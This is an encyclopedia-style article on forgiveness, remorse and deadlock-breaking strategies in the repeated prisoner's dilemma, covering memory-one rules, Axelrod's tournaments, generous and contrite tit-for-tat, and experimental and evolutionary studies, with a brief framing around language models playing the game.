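# Forgiveness and deadlock-breaking strategies in repeated games played by AI models

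## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its standard strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the repeated (or iterated) version, the same two players meet over many rounds and remember earlier ones, so either can respond to a defection later. Political scientists, economists and biologists have long used the repeated game to study how cooperation can survive among self-interested players. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the game because people increasingly rely on these models for decisions that affect others. Researchers are often interested in whether, after cooperation breaks down, the victim of a defection cooperates again, the offender makes amends, and two players who are both defecting can return to cooperation.

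### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute whose interest in game theory had to do with nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor holds two partners in crime in separate cells and offers each of them freedom in return for a confession that convicts the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the partner, not with the prosecutor) and confessing counts as defecting. Most later work drops the prison sentences and uses points:

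| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. Two players who reason this way end up with 1 point each, although both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion.

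Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A player who switches to cooperating while the other still defects drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting.

When the game repeats, two players could take turns exploiting each other, but each would average only 2.5 points a round by alternating between 5 and 0. Steady cooperation gives each player 3 points a round, so it is the best the pair can do.

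### Why the end of the game matters

In Flood and Dresher's first experiment, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and often cooperated. John Nash remarked that rational play in a repeated game can differ from rational play in a single round.

Whether repetition leads to cooperation depends on how the game ends. Suppose both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten, they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine, both can foresee this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points, whereas cooperation throughout would have given each of them 30.

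People do not play like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that behaviour in long games of known length differs little from behaviour in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. The argument seems to require too much certainty. If one player sees even a slight chance that the other will not always defect, it can be rational to cooperate for many rounds. The argument also has to hold at every point the game could reach, so even after eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each player must expect the other to defect next.

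Hiding the exact number of rounds does not by itself solve the problem, because players can start the backward induction from any upper limit they both know. For example, a shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they will do business fewer than a trillion times, so in principle they could reason back from the trillionth sale.

The usual way out is a stopping probability: after every round the game ends with the same chance, w. There is then no last round to reason back from, and however long the two have been playing, they can expect the same number of rounds still to come. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, use w in this sense, so that w = 1 gives the one-shot game and w = 0.01 gives a game of 100 rounds on average. (Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments made the repeated game famous, used the same letter for the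 opposite quantity, the chance that the players meet again.)

The chance of another round, 1 − w, is also the discount factor, δ. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. The mathematics is the same whether the players expect the game to stop or care less about later points. A payoff of *a* in every round is worth *a* + *a*δ + *a*δ² + … = *a*/(1 − δ).

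### Rules that look back one round

A strategy for the repeated game must specify a move for every possible history, and the number of histories grows very fast with the number of rounds. Much of the theory therefore concentrates on memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities fully describe such a strategy. The first is the probability of cooperating in the opening round. The other four are for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first: p_CC after mutual cooperation, p_CD after cooperating while the other player defected, p_DC after defecting while the other player cooperated, and p_DD after mutual defection.

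The last three probabilities describe what a player does after at least one player has defected. Forgiveness, in the narrow sense, is p_CD, the probability of cooperating right after being exploited. Remorse is p_DC, the probability of cooperating right after exploiting the other player, and the term doesn't imply any feelings. Deadlock breaking is p_DD, the probability of cooperating right after both players defected.

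The seven rules below are the ones that Pal and colleagues list as the popular memory-one strategies.

| Strategy | Opening | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect whatever happens |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cooperate whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the other's last move |
| Grim trigger (memory-one version) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate only after mutual cooperation |
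| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, change it if it earned 1 or 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | Tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass with small probability q |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Retaliate once, then cooperate again |

Every rule here except always defect opens with cooperation and keeps cooperating for as long as the other player does. Any two of those six will cooperate until the game ends, barring mistakes, so an observer can see how they differ only after a defection.

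Forgiver's name is a little misleading, because its p_CD is 0 and it always answers exploitation with a defection. In the round after that, it cooperates no matter what the other player did in the meantime, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the other player to cooperate first. Generous tit-for-tat is the only conditional rule in the table that forgives in the narrow sense of sometimes cooperating right after being exploited. It does so with probability q, which can be set freely, though too large a q invites exploitation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tests models against thirteen fixed opponents, sets q at 10 per cent.

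Grim trigger does not fit the notation well. The true rule is to cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever, so a player must remember a defection however long ago it happened. The memory-one version, (1, 0, 0, 0), produces the same moves as long as neither player makes a mistake, because after its first defection the mutual cooperation that would restart it never recurs. If both players accidentally cooperate in the same round, however, the memory-one version resumes cooperating, while the true rule continues to defect. The memory-one version also keeps defecting after its own accidental defection, whereas the true rule calls for defection only after the opponent has defected. A player who sees only the last round cannot follow the true rule, so (1, 0, 0, 0) is an approximation whenever an experimenter shows a model only one round.

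Other well-known rules also need a longer memory. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. Gradual tit-for-tat responds to each new defection with a longer run of defections than the last, then cooperates twice to restore mutual cooperation. But William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that, for many purposes, it is enough to consider memory-one rules when analyzing the infinitely repeated game.

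### When the threat of retaliation deters

A player facing grim trigger has in effect two options. Cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 once, and after that the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too, for 1 point a round from the second round onwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. So grim trigger's extreme threat sustains cooperation even in short games, as long as there is always at least an even chance of another round. At exactly an even chance, the game lasts two rounds on average.

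Tit-for-tat punishes less, and an exploiter has a third option. Defecting forever against it earns exactly what it earns against grim trigger, 5 and then a run of 1s, so δ ≥ 1/2 is again enough to make that unattractive. But the exploiter can also defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then defect again. The payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good when

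3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this reduces to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. The chance that the game ends after each round can therefore be at most one in three. More complicated plans don't need checking, because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the exploiter's last move.

At δ = 0.6, which lies between the two thresholds, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 7.5 points by always cooperating and only 6.5 by always defecting, but about 7.8 by defecting every other round. Grim trigger would deter both kinds of defection.

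Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver do worse by the same calculation. Both retaliate once against a player who always defects, then cooperate again after the round of mutual defection, which gives the defector another 5 points. The defector's payoffs run 5, 1, 5, 1. Over two rounds, defecting earns 5 + δ and cooperating earns 3 + 3δ, so cooperating does as well only at δ = 1, when the game never ends. Pal and colleagues likewise report that Forgiver stops being a Nash equilibrium as soon as there is any chance of the game stopping. The failure is largely due to the standard payoffs, under which 5 + 1 equals 3 + 3. If the reward for exploiting the other player were 4 instead of 5, both rules would deter a persistent defector from δ = 1/2 upwards.

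A tit-for-tat player's threat to retaliate can deter defection, but the player may do better by not carrying it out. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. If the victim retaliates, the two fall into alternating retaliation, and the victim's payoffs from then on are 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on. If the victim lets the defection pass, they are 3 in every round. Whenever δ is above 2/3, which is high enough for the threat to deter defection, the victim does better by letting it pass. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect in general, meaning that it does not prescribe a best reply in every situation the game could reach. Grim trigger avoids this problem once both players have switched to permanent defection, because a player who then cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what the other does. However, under grim trigger a single mistake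 ends cooperation permanently.

These thresholds mark where cooperation becomes possible, but they don't show that players will cooperate, because the game has other equilibria. Always defect is a best reply to itself at every value of δ, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium. If players are patient enough, a family of results known as the folk theorem implies that for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which mutual cooperation takes up that fraction.

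### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Axelrod set up a tournament to test which strategies do well. He invited professional game theorists to submit computer programs, and each program played every other program and a copy of itself. Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod’s Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, reports that the first tournament had fourteen entries and matches of 200 rounds, and was run five times to even out luck. The field included RANDOM, Axelrod's own program, which cooperated or defected by chance. Tit-for-tat, the simplest program, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first. Axelrod then sent out the full results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received sixty-two, and tit-for-tat won again even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

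Tit-for-tat won on total score without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. It defects only in the round after the other player has defected, so it can never defect more often than its opponent. With these payoffs, a match ends level unless the opponent defects in the last round, which puts the opponent 5 points ahead. Tit-for-tat had the highest total because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation, while more aggressive programs beat individual opponents but lowered both players' scores.

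Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is *nice*, meaning it never defects first; the eight nice programs in the first tournament took the top eight places. It is *retaliatory*, which makes it hard to exploit. It is *forgiving*, meaning it cooperates with a player who has defected in the past, as long as that player did not defect in the previous round. And it is *clear*, so other players can work out what it is doing and adjust.

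Axelrod uses "forgiving" more broadly than p_CD measures, so tit-for-tat counts as forgiving in his sense even though its p_CD is 0. It always retaliates after a defection, but then returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, which p_DC measures. Grim trigger is unforgiving in both senses because it never cooperates again after a defection.

Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton applied the result to evolution in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981). They argued that cooperation based on reciprocity can start in a population that has none, thrive among many different strategies, and resist invasion once established.

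The tournaments are less clear evidence that tit-for-tat is a good strategy in general, because no strategy is best against every field. Always defect would win against programs that ignored earlier moves, for example, but would do worse than always cooperate if the other programs all played grim trigger. Axelrod tested for this by rerunning the second tournament on paper, each time making one of five representative strategies five times as common, and tit-for-tat still came first in all but one of the reruns. Later work has been less favourable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues that split the entrants of the first tournament into random groups and had the group winners play a final. The programs that had originally finished second and sixth did considerably better than tit-for-tat. A 2011 study by Kretz found that rankings among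 short-memory strategies shift with the payoff values. Researchers also staged new contests in 2004 and 2005 for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, and tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one closest to his original design. The top two programs in that contest were both far more complicated than tit-for-tat, which casts more doubt on the value of clarity than on that of the other three properties.

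## Forgiveness after being exploited

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament despite scoring badly in some matches. One was against JOSS, a program that also copied the other player's last move, except that it defected one time in ten after the other player had cooperated. JOSS made its first such defection on move 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated on move 7, JOSS retaliated on move 8, and they kept alternating defections until JOSS made another unprovoked defection on move 25. From then on, both defected for the rest of the 200 moves. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

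Either program could have ended the first exchange by not retaliating against a single defection. Researchers can calculate fairly exactly how often a player can safely do this, but they use the word "forgiving" for several things.

### Three meanings of forgiveness

Forgiveness in the narrow sense means cooperating right after being exploited, and its probability is written p_CD. Some studies instead report a pooled forgiveness rate, the probability of cooperating after any defection by the opponent, whatever the player's own last move. Axelrod uses the term to mean returning to cooperation once the opponent has done so.

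Suppose an opponent cooperates, defects twice and then cooperates again. Four of the standard strategies respond as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | C | D | D | C | C |
| **Grim trigger** | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | D | D | C |
| **Forgiver** | C | C | D | C | C |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | C | C | C | D | C |

The player is responding to a defection in rounds 3 and 4, and to the opponent's return to cooperation in round 5. Of these rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates only in round 5, so it is forgiving only in Axelrod's sense. Grim trigger isn't forgiving in any sense.

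Forgiver and tit-for-two-tats each cooperated in one of the two rounds that followed a defection, so both have a pooled rate of 50 per cent. Forgiver cooperated only after mutual defection. It retaliated the one time the opponent exploited it, in round 2, so its narrow rate is zero. The opponent exploited tit-for-two-tats twice, and tit-for-two-tats cooperated after the first defection but not the second, so its narrow rate is 50 per cent.

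The pooled rate also depends on how often each outcome occurs in the match. If a player forgives 60 per cent of the time after being exploited but never cooperates after mutual defection, its pooled rate over 5 rounds of exploitation and 45 rounds of mutual defection is 6 per cent.

### How much forgiveness a player can afford

Too large a q in generous tit-for-tat invites exploitation. Per Molander worked out the highest safe level in 1985, for games that go on indefinitely. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to defect, 5 points), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, 0). The highest safe q is the smaller of

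1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The expression 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) is the highest forgiveness probability q at which an opponent can't gain, on average, by defecting once and then going back to cooperating. The defection earns the opponent an extra T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and retaliation lowers the opponent's payoff by R − S, or 3 points. The opponent has no average gain as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3.

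The expression (R − P)/(T − P) is the limit on q that keeps an opponent from gaining by always defecting. Such an opponent gets 5 points when the generous player forgives a defection, which happens with probability q, and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q points a round. Cooperating would earn 3, so q can be at most 1/2. With the standard payoffs, the occasional defector sets a lower limit of 1/3. Always defecting would set the lower limit in a game where defecting gained more against a defector than against a cooperator.

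These limits shrink if the game may end soon, because an opponent may escape retaliation. If another round follows with probability δ, a single defection gains nothing as long as 2 ≤ 3δ(1 − q), so q can be at most 1 − 2/(3δ). At δ = 0.9, a player can let about 26 per cent of defections pass. At δ = 2/3 the limit is zero, and below that even ordinary tit-for-tat fails to deter defection. A q of 10 per cent still deters defection if δ is at least about 0.74.

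A player can get most of the benefit of forgiveness while staying well below the limit. If two tit-for-tat players meet for a very long time and each does the opposite of what it intended in 1 per cent of rounds, they spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and a quarter in each kind of exploitation, for an average of 2.25 points a round. If both let 10 per cent of defections pass, they average about 2.90. At the limit of 1/3, they average about 2.97.

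### Forgiving by rule instead of by chance

Generous tit-for-tat looks back only one round, so it can only choose at random which defections to forgive. A player with a longer memory can choose based on who was at fault, as contrite tit-for-tat does (see the next section), or on how many times the opponent has defected, as tit-for-two-tats and Gradual do.

Tit-for-two-tats ignores any isolated defection, so a single mistake between two such players does no lasting damage. Axelrod had sent this program to prospective entrants as a sample submission, and he later calculated that it would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. He took this as a sign that even expert strategists underrate forgiveness. However, an opponent can predict exactly which defections tit-for-two-tats will overlook. An opponent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points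 a round, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. The same opponent averages only 3 points against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, no more than cooperation would have earned, because it can't tell which defections will be forgiven.

Gradual defects once after the opponent's first defection, twice after the second, and so on, and it cooperates for two rounds after each punishment. The second cooperative round is useful against an opponent who retaliates. Suppose a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake. Gradual defects in the next round. In the round after that, Gradual cooperates while tit-for-tat copies its defection. Gradual then cooperates a second time regardless, tit-for-tat copies its first cooperation, and both players are cooperating again. Two tit-for-tat players would have kept taking turns defecting. But Gradual's punishments add up quickly in a match with many mistakes. Three isolated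 mistakes lead to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 rounds of punishment, and ten lead to 55.

Players can also agree on a punishment of fixed length. After either player defects, both defect for a set number of rounds and then cooperate again, whatever happened in the meantime. The same defection starts the count for both, so they return to cooperation in the same round.

With the standard payoffs, a defection gains 2 points at once, and each round of mutual defection that follows costs the defector 2 points compared with cooperation. A punishment of *n* rounds therefore deters defection if

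δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is enough to deter exploitation only if the game never ends. Two rounds are enough from about δ = 0.62 and three from about δ = 0.54, while grim trigger, which punishes forever, works from δ = 0.5. Three rounds of punishment therefore deter almost as well as grim trigger, and they let cooperation resume afterwards. The threat is also as credible as grim trigger's, because a player who cooperates alone during the punishment doesn't shorten the punishment.

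The same idea works in games with a deadline. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) study players who can revise their moves at random moments before a deadline, with only the final moves counting. Grim trigger had been the only known kind of equilibrium strategy for these games. Hao and colleagues propose a strategy that responds to any deviation by defecting for a set fraction of the remaining time and then returns to the cooperative plan. They derive the conditions under which it is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and report that it did better than grim trigger in their simulations.

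### Grim trigger in a population that makes mistakes

Even extremely rare mistakes hurt grim trigger in the long run. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) model a population in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and declines when it earns less. A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures from which it takes over the population. Dal Bó and Pujals call the basin uniformly large if there is some fixed share of newcomers, say 5 per cent, that the strategy can repel whatever strategies the newcomers use, provided that players are patient enough and mistakes rare enough.

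They prove that grim trigger has no such basin (in their version, a defection by either player sets it off). The proof constructs a rival strategy that plays exactly like grim trigger, except that it starts afresh if both players defect in the first round. Both strategies call for cooperation in that round, so a joint defection happens only when both players slip at once. The two strategies earn the same in every other case, so which one spreads depends entirely on what happens after this unlikely event.

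After a joint defection, two grim trigger players earn 1 point a round from then on, while two rivals go back to earning 3. A rival that meets grim trigger cooperates once, gets 0 instead of 1, and then defects as well. It therefore risks one point for a gain that grows with the expected length of the game. With the standard payoffs and no later mistakes, rivals take over if they make up more than about 6 per cent of the population at δ = 0.9, or about half a per cent at δ = 0.99. This threshold shrinks towards zero as players become more patient.

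The result extends to every strategy that, after some sequence of moves, will never cooperate again. Dal Bó and Pujals also show that win-stay lose-shift has a uniformly large basin under certain conditions. The standard payoffs don't meet these conditions, because a persistent defector does better than a cooperator against win-stay lose-shift whenever the game might end.

The theorem is weaker support for forgiveness than it may sound. Its definition of forgiving covers any strategy that never gives up on cooperation for good, including win-stay lose-shift, which always retaliates right after being exploited. Dal Bó and Pujals also designed the rival to beat grim trigger, and a real population may not contain anyone who plays like that rival.

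### How people play when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people deal with such mistakes. They had 384 volunteers at Harvard play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, each with a new partner. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew this rate and were told when their own move had been reversed, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. When the partner gained only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium.

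The researchers looked at games in which both players had cooperated until one defected, and measured how often the other kept cooperating. They call this leniency. It is close to p_CD but covers only the partner's first defection. In the last four games of each session, players were lenient 63 per cent of the time at a benefit of 4, 67 per cent at 5 and 66 per cent at 8. They were much less lenient at a benefit of 3, for which the researchers report 17 per cent in the text and 29 per cent in a table.

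People were more lenient when a defection might have been an accident. At a benefit of 8, leniency was 42 per cent in games without mistakes, 77 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 66 per cent when it reversed one in eight. The difference between 42 and 66 per cent is only marginally significant. Many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Players who gave more away in a separate task with no strategic element were no more lenient, which suggests that generosity was not the reason.

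Fudenberg and colleagues use "forgiveness" only for cooperating again after punishing a partner. Players did this in only 18 to 33 per cent of cases when the benefit was 4 or more and the computer reversed one move in eight. This measure excludes p_CD. It combines cooperation after mutual defection with cooperation after the punisher has exploited a partner who was already cooperating again.

Many players were lenient but unforgiving. The researchers estimated what share of players used each of twenty strategies. At a benefit of 4, the most common strategy, with 28 per cent, was a version of grim trigger that defects forever after three consecutive rounds with a defection. A player using it has a high p_CD at first but isn't forgiving at all in Axelrod's sense. Tit-for-two-tats was more common at higher benefits and reached 20 per cent at a benefit of 8. In every treatment with one reversed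 move in eight, the estimated shares were zero for win-stay lose-shift and for a fixed punishment of two rounds.

Hardly any of this leniency looks like generous tit-for-tat. When the researchers added strategies that forgive at random, they found that most of the leniency still came from players who looked back more than one round, though they describe this analysis as a first step. For such players, p_CD varies with the number of earlier defections.

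When the benefit of cooperation was 4 or more, the highest-scoring strategy that players used was always a lenient one. At a benefit of 8, for example, tit-for-two-tats would have earned about 29.7 points a game against the mix of strategies in the experiment, compared with 21.0 for always defecting. Even so, an estimated 23 per cent of players always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating and so never found out how much it would have earned them.

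A 2016 study by Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the repeat as successful because it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### The cost of forgiving a persistent defector

At a benefit of 3, the results reversed. Always defecting was the most common strategy and had the highest expected score, 3.7 points a game, while tit-for-two-tats would have earned 1.5. This fits the usual objection to forgiveness, that it invites exploitation. Axelrod concedes in his 1984 book *The evolution of cooperation* that the best level of forgiveness depends on the environment. Generosity makes sense if the main danger is endless mutual retaliation, but less so if many opponents will defect whatever happens.

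Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 cooperates with a persistent defector in one round out of three. It gets 0 points in those rounds and 1 point in the others, an average of 2/3 of a point a round. Tit-for-tat gets 1 point in every round after the first. The defector averages 7/3 points, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating, so Molander's limit gives it no reason to defect. But this doesn't help a generous player whose opponent isn't responding to incentives.

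The loss also continues for as long as the game does. Over a hundred rounds, generous tit-for-tat scores about 33 points less than it would by always defecting, because its chance of forgiving a defection stays the same however many came before. At q = 0.1 the loss would be about 10 points, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller value, since the larger one adds little between two forgiving players. Tit-for-two-tats loses 2 points against the same opponent, one in each of the first two rounds.

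Whether generosity is a successful strategy depends on how common persistent defectors are. In a population containing only persistent defectors and generous tit-for-tat players with q = 1/3, the generous players earn more than the defectors as long as defectors make up less than two thirds of the population. Above that, the generous players earn less and die out. Tit-for-tat can spread from a much smaller initial share of the population, because in a long match it loses almost nothing to a defector.

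Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund saw this happen in a 1992 simulation. They started with equal numbers of a hundred strategies, each of which responded only to the opponent's last move. Ninety-nine were chosen at random, and the other was a near copy of tit-for-tat that cooperated 99 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1 per cent after defection. At first the strategy closest to always defect spread and seemed about to eliminate the rest. The near copy of tit-for-tat then began to grow and looked like the eventual winner. Much later, a more generous strategy took over the whole population. It was the closest of the hundred to always cooperating after cooperation and cooperating a third of the time after defection, which is Molander's limit. The generous strategy could take over only after a harsher one had displaced the defectors, and Sigmund told Discover magazine that he didn't want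 to give the impression that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

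## Guilt, remorse and justified retaliation

A victim can end an exchange of defections by forgiving, and the offender can end it by accepting retaliation. JOSS defected without provocation on move 6, and tit-for-tat retaliated on move 7. If JOSS had not retaliated in turn, both programs would have been cooperating again on move 8. The biologist Richard Dawkins described a strategy called Remorseful Prober, which defects now and then, as JOSS does, but accepts the retaliation that follows.

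The phrase "guilt-based retaliation" has no settled definition. It could mean remorse, where a player that has just exploited the other cooperates in the next round with probability p_DC. It could also mean retaliation that depends on fault, where a player punishes an unprovoked defection but accepts punishment for its own. The second meaning fits the words better, since remorse isn't a kind of retaliation, but it requires a way to decide who is at fault.

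### Standing and contrite tit-for-tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a strategy based on players' standing in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, and Robert Boyd took it up in a 1989 paper on mistakes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund give the rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997). After every round, each player is in either good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the defection was justified, meaning the player was in good standing beforehand and the opponent was not.

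Contrite tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and defects only if it is in good standing and its opponent is in bad standing. If two players using this strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they return to cooperation.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offender's move** | C | D (mistake) | C | C |
| **Victim's move** | C | C | D | C |
| **Offender's standing afterwards** | good | bad | good | good |
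| **Victim's standing afterwards** | good | good | good | good |

The victim's defection in round 3 is justified, so the offender has no grounds to retaliate in round 4. An ordinary tit-for-tat player would retaliate anyway. Each contrite player earns 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, compared with 6 without the mistake.

Both players also have an incentive to follow the rule. A victim who retaliates against a contrite offender earns 5 points and then goes back to earning 3, so the victim gains by retaliating, whereas a patient victim under ordinary tit-for-tat does not. The offender could defect again in round 3 to get 1 point instead of 0, but this would delay the return to cooperation by a round and is worthwhile only if δ is below 1/3. Deterring deliberate defection requires δ to be at least 2/3, as with tit-for-tat. Sugden showed that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when players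 occasionally make mistakes, meaning that anyone who departs from the rule against contrite opponents earns less than by following it.

A contrite player loses only 1 point against a persistent defector, in the opening round, while a generous player keeps losing points for the whole match. Two contrite players also do slightly better together than two generous players with q = 1/3, averaging about 2.98 points a round compared with 2.97 when each player does the opposite of what it intended in 1 per cent of rounds.

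However, contrition depends on the opponent more than generosity does. A contrite player makes up for its own mistakes, but it still punishes an opponent's mistake and relies on the opponent to accept the punishment. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to mistakes, but that contrite tit-for-tat is even better at quickly restoring cooperation when they have.

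Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations in which players sometimes made mistakes and new strategies kept appearing. They started 100 runs with only persistent defectors and set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 5.5 points instead of the standard 5. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it took over in 79 of the runs. These strategies took over in 71 when the payoff was 3.5 points, and they were also the main outcome at 5 points. But every simulated player used the same rules of standing, so the simulations don't show how a shared idea of fault arises.

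A contrite player has no single p_CD because it always punishes unprovoked defections and never punishes justified ones. To tell them apart, it has to keep track of both players' standing from round to round. Remembering any fixed number of recent moves isn't enough, because in a long run of alternating defections only the player who started it is at fault, and the first defection may be further back than the player can remember.

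### When the players disagree about fault

The mistakes in these examples are all errors of action, where a player means to cooperate but defects, and both players see the defection. In an error of perception, a player cooperates but the opponent believes it defected. Contrite tit-for-tat handles errors of perception badly because it needs the players to agree on who is in good standing. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes standing as public information that the strategy requires.

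Suppose two contrite players, A and B, both cooperate in round 2, but A thinks that B defected.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B's move** | C | C (A sees D) | C | D | C | D |
| **B's standing in A's view** | good | bad | good | bad | good | bad |
| **A's standing in B's view** | good | good | bad | good | bad | good |

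A defects in round 3 to punish B. B believes it did nothing wrong, so it treats the defection as unprovoked and punishes A in round 4. A thinks the matter was settled in round 3, so it sees this as B's second unprovoked defection. Each player considers itself in good standing throughout and all of its own defections justified. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2.5 points a round, until another error breaks the pattern.

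Generous tit-for-tat can escape this cycle because it cooperates after some defections, regardless of whose fault they were. Win-stay lose-shift also recovers. After the same misperception, A defects in round 3, both defect in round 4, and both cooperate in round 5.

Boerlijst and colleagues propose Prudent Pavlov, a more cautious version of win-stay lose-shift (also called Pavlov). After either player defects, it returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error because it keeps track of why it defected and does not depend on its opponent's standing. With the standard payoffs, it is evolutionarily stable if δ is above about 0.62. An agreed punishment of two rounds has the same threshold because it punishes a defection equally. A persistent defector can exploit Prudent Pavlov in one round out of three, compared with every other round for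 win-stay lose-shift. Prudent Pavlov itself exploits opponents who always cooperate.

### Guilt as a cost to the offender

Contrite tit-for-tat makes amends by accepting a bad payoff for one round. In other models, the offender takes a separate deduction from its payoff, called guilt. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) studied a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In their main example, a player who cooperates loses *c* = 1 point and the other player gains *b* = 2 points, and a match lasts ten rounds.

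Some players in the model feel no guilt. For others, guilt reduces their payoff by γ whenever they defect. Some guilt-prone players who start by defecting switch to cooperation after this loss, while others keep defecting.

When players felt guilty about every defection, whatever the opponent was doing, guilt did not lead to cooperation. Guilt-free defectors dominated at every value of γ, since guilt-prone players paid for defecting against opponents who defected without paying anything. The result changed when players felt guilty only if the opponent had cooperated or had also shown guilt. Guilt-prone players who reformed then had the advantage in a population split between them and either kind of persistent defector, provided that

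*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*),

where Ω is the number of rounds. In the example, γ has to be between 1 and 9 points. If guilt costs less than *c*, players who pay it and continue to defect do better than those who reform. The upper limit is what two players gain by cooperating in the nine rounds after the first, and if guilt costs more than this, guilt-free defectors have the advantage. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the corresponding limits for a ten-round match are 1.5 and 18 points.

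These limits come from comparing two strategies at a time. When all five strategies in the model competed, reforming players were the most common only for γ between roughly 1 and 1.5 at *b* = 2, and between roughly 1 and 5 at *b* = 4. Guilt also has to set in early, because if players feel it only after several defections, fewer rounds of cooperation remain to offset it and the upper limit falls.

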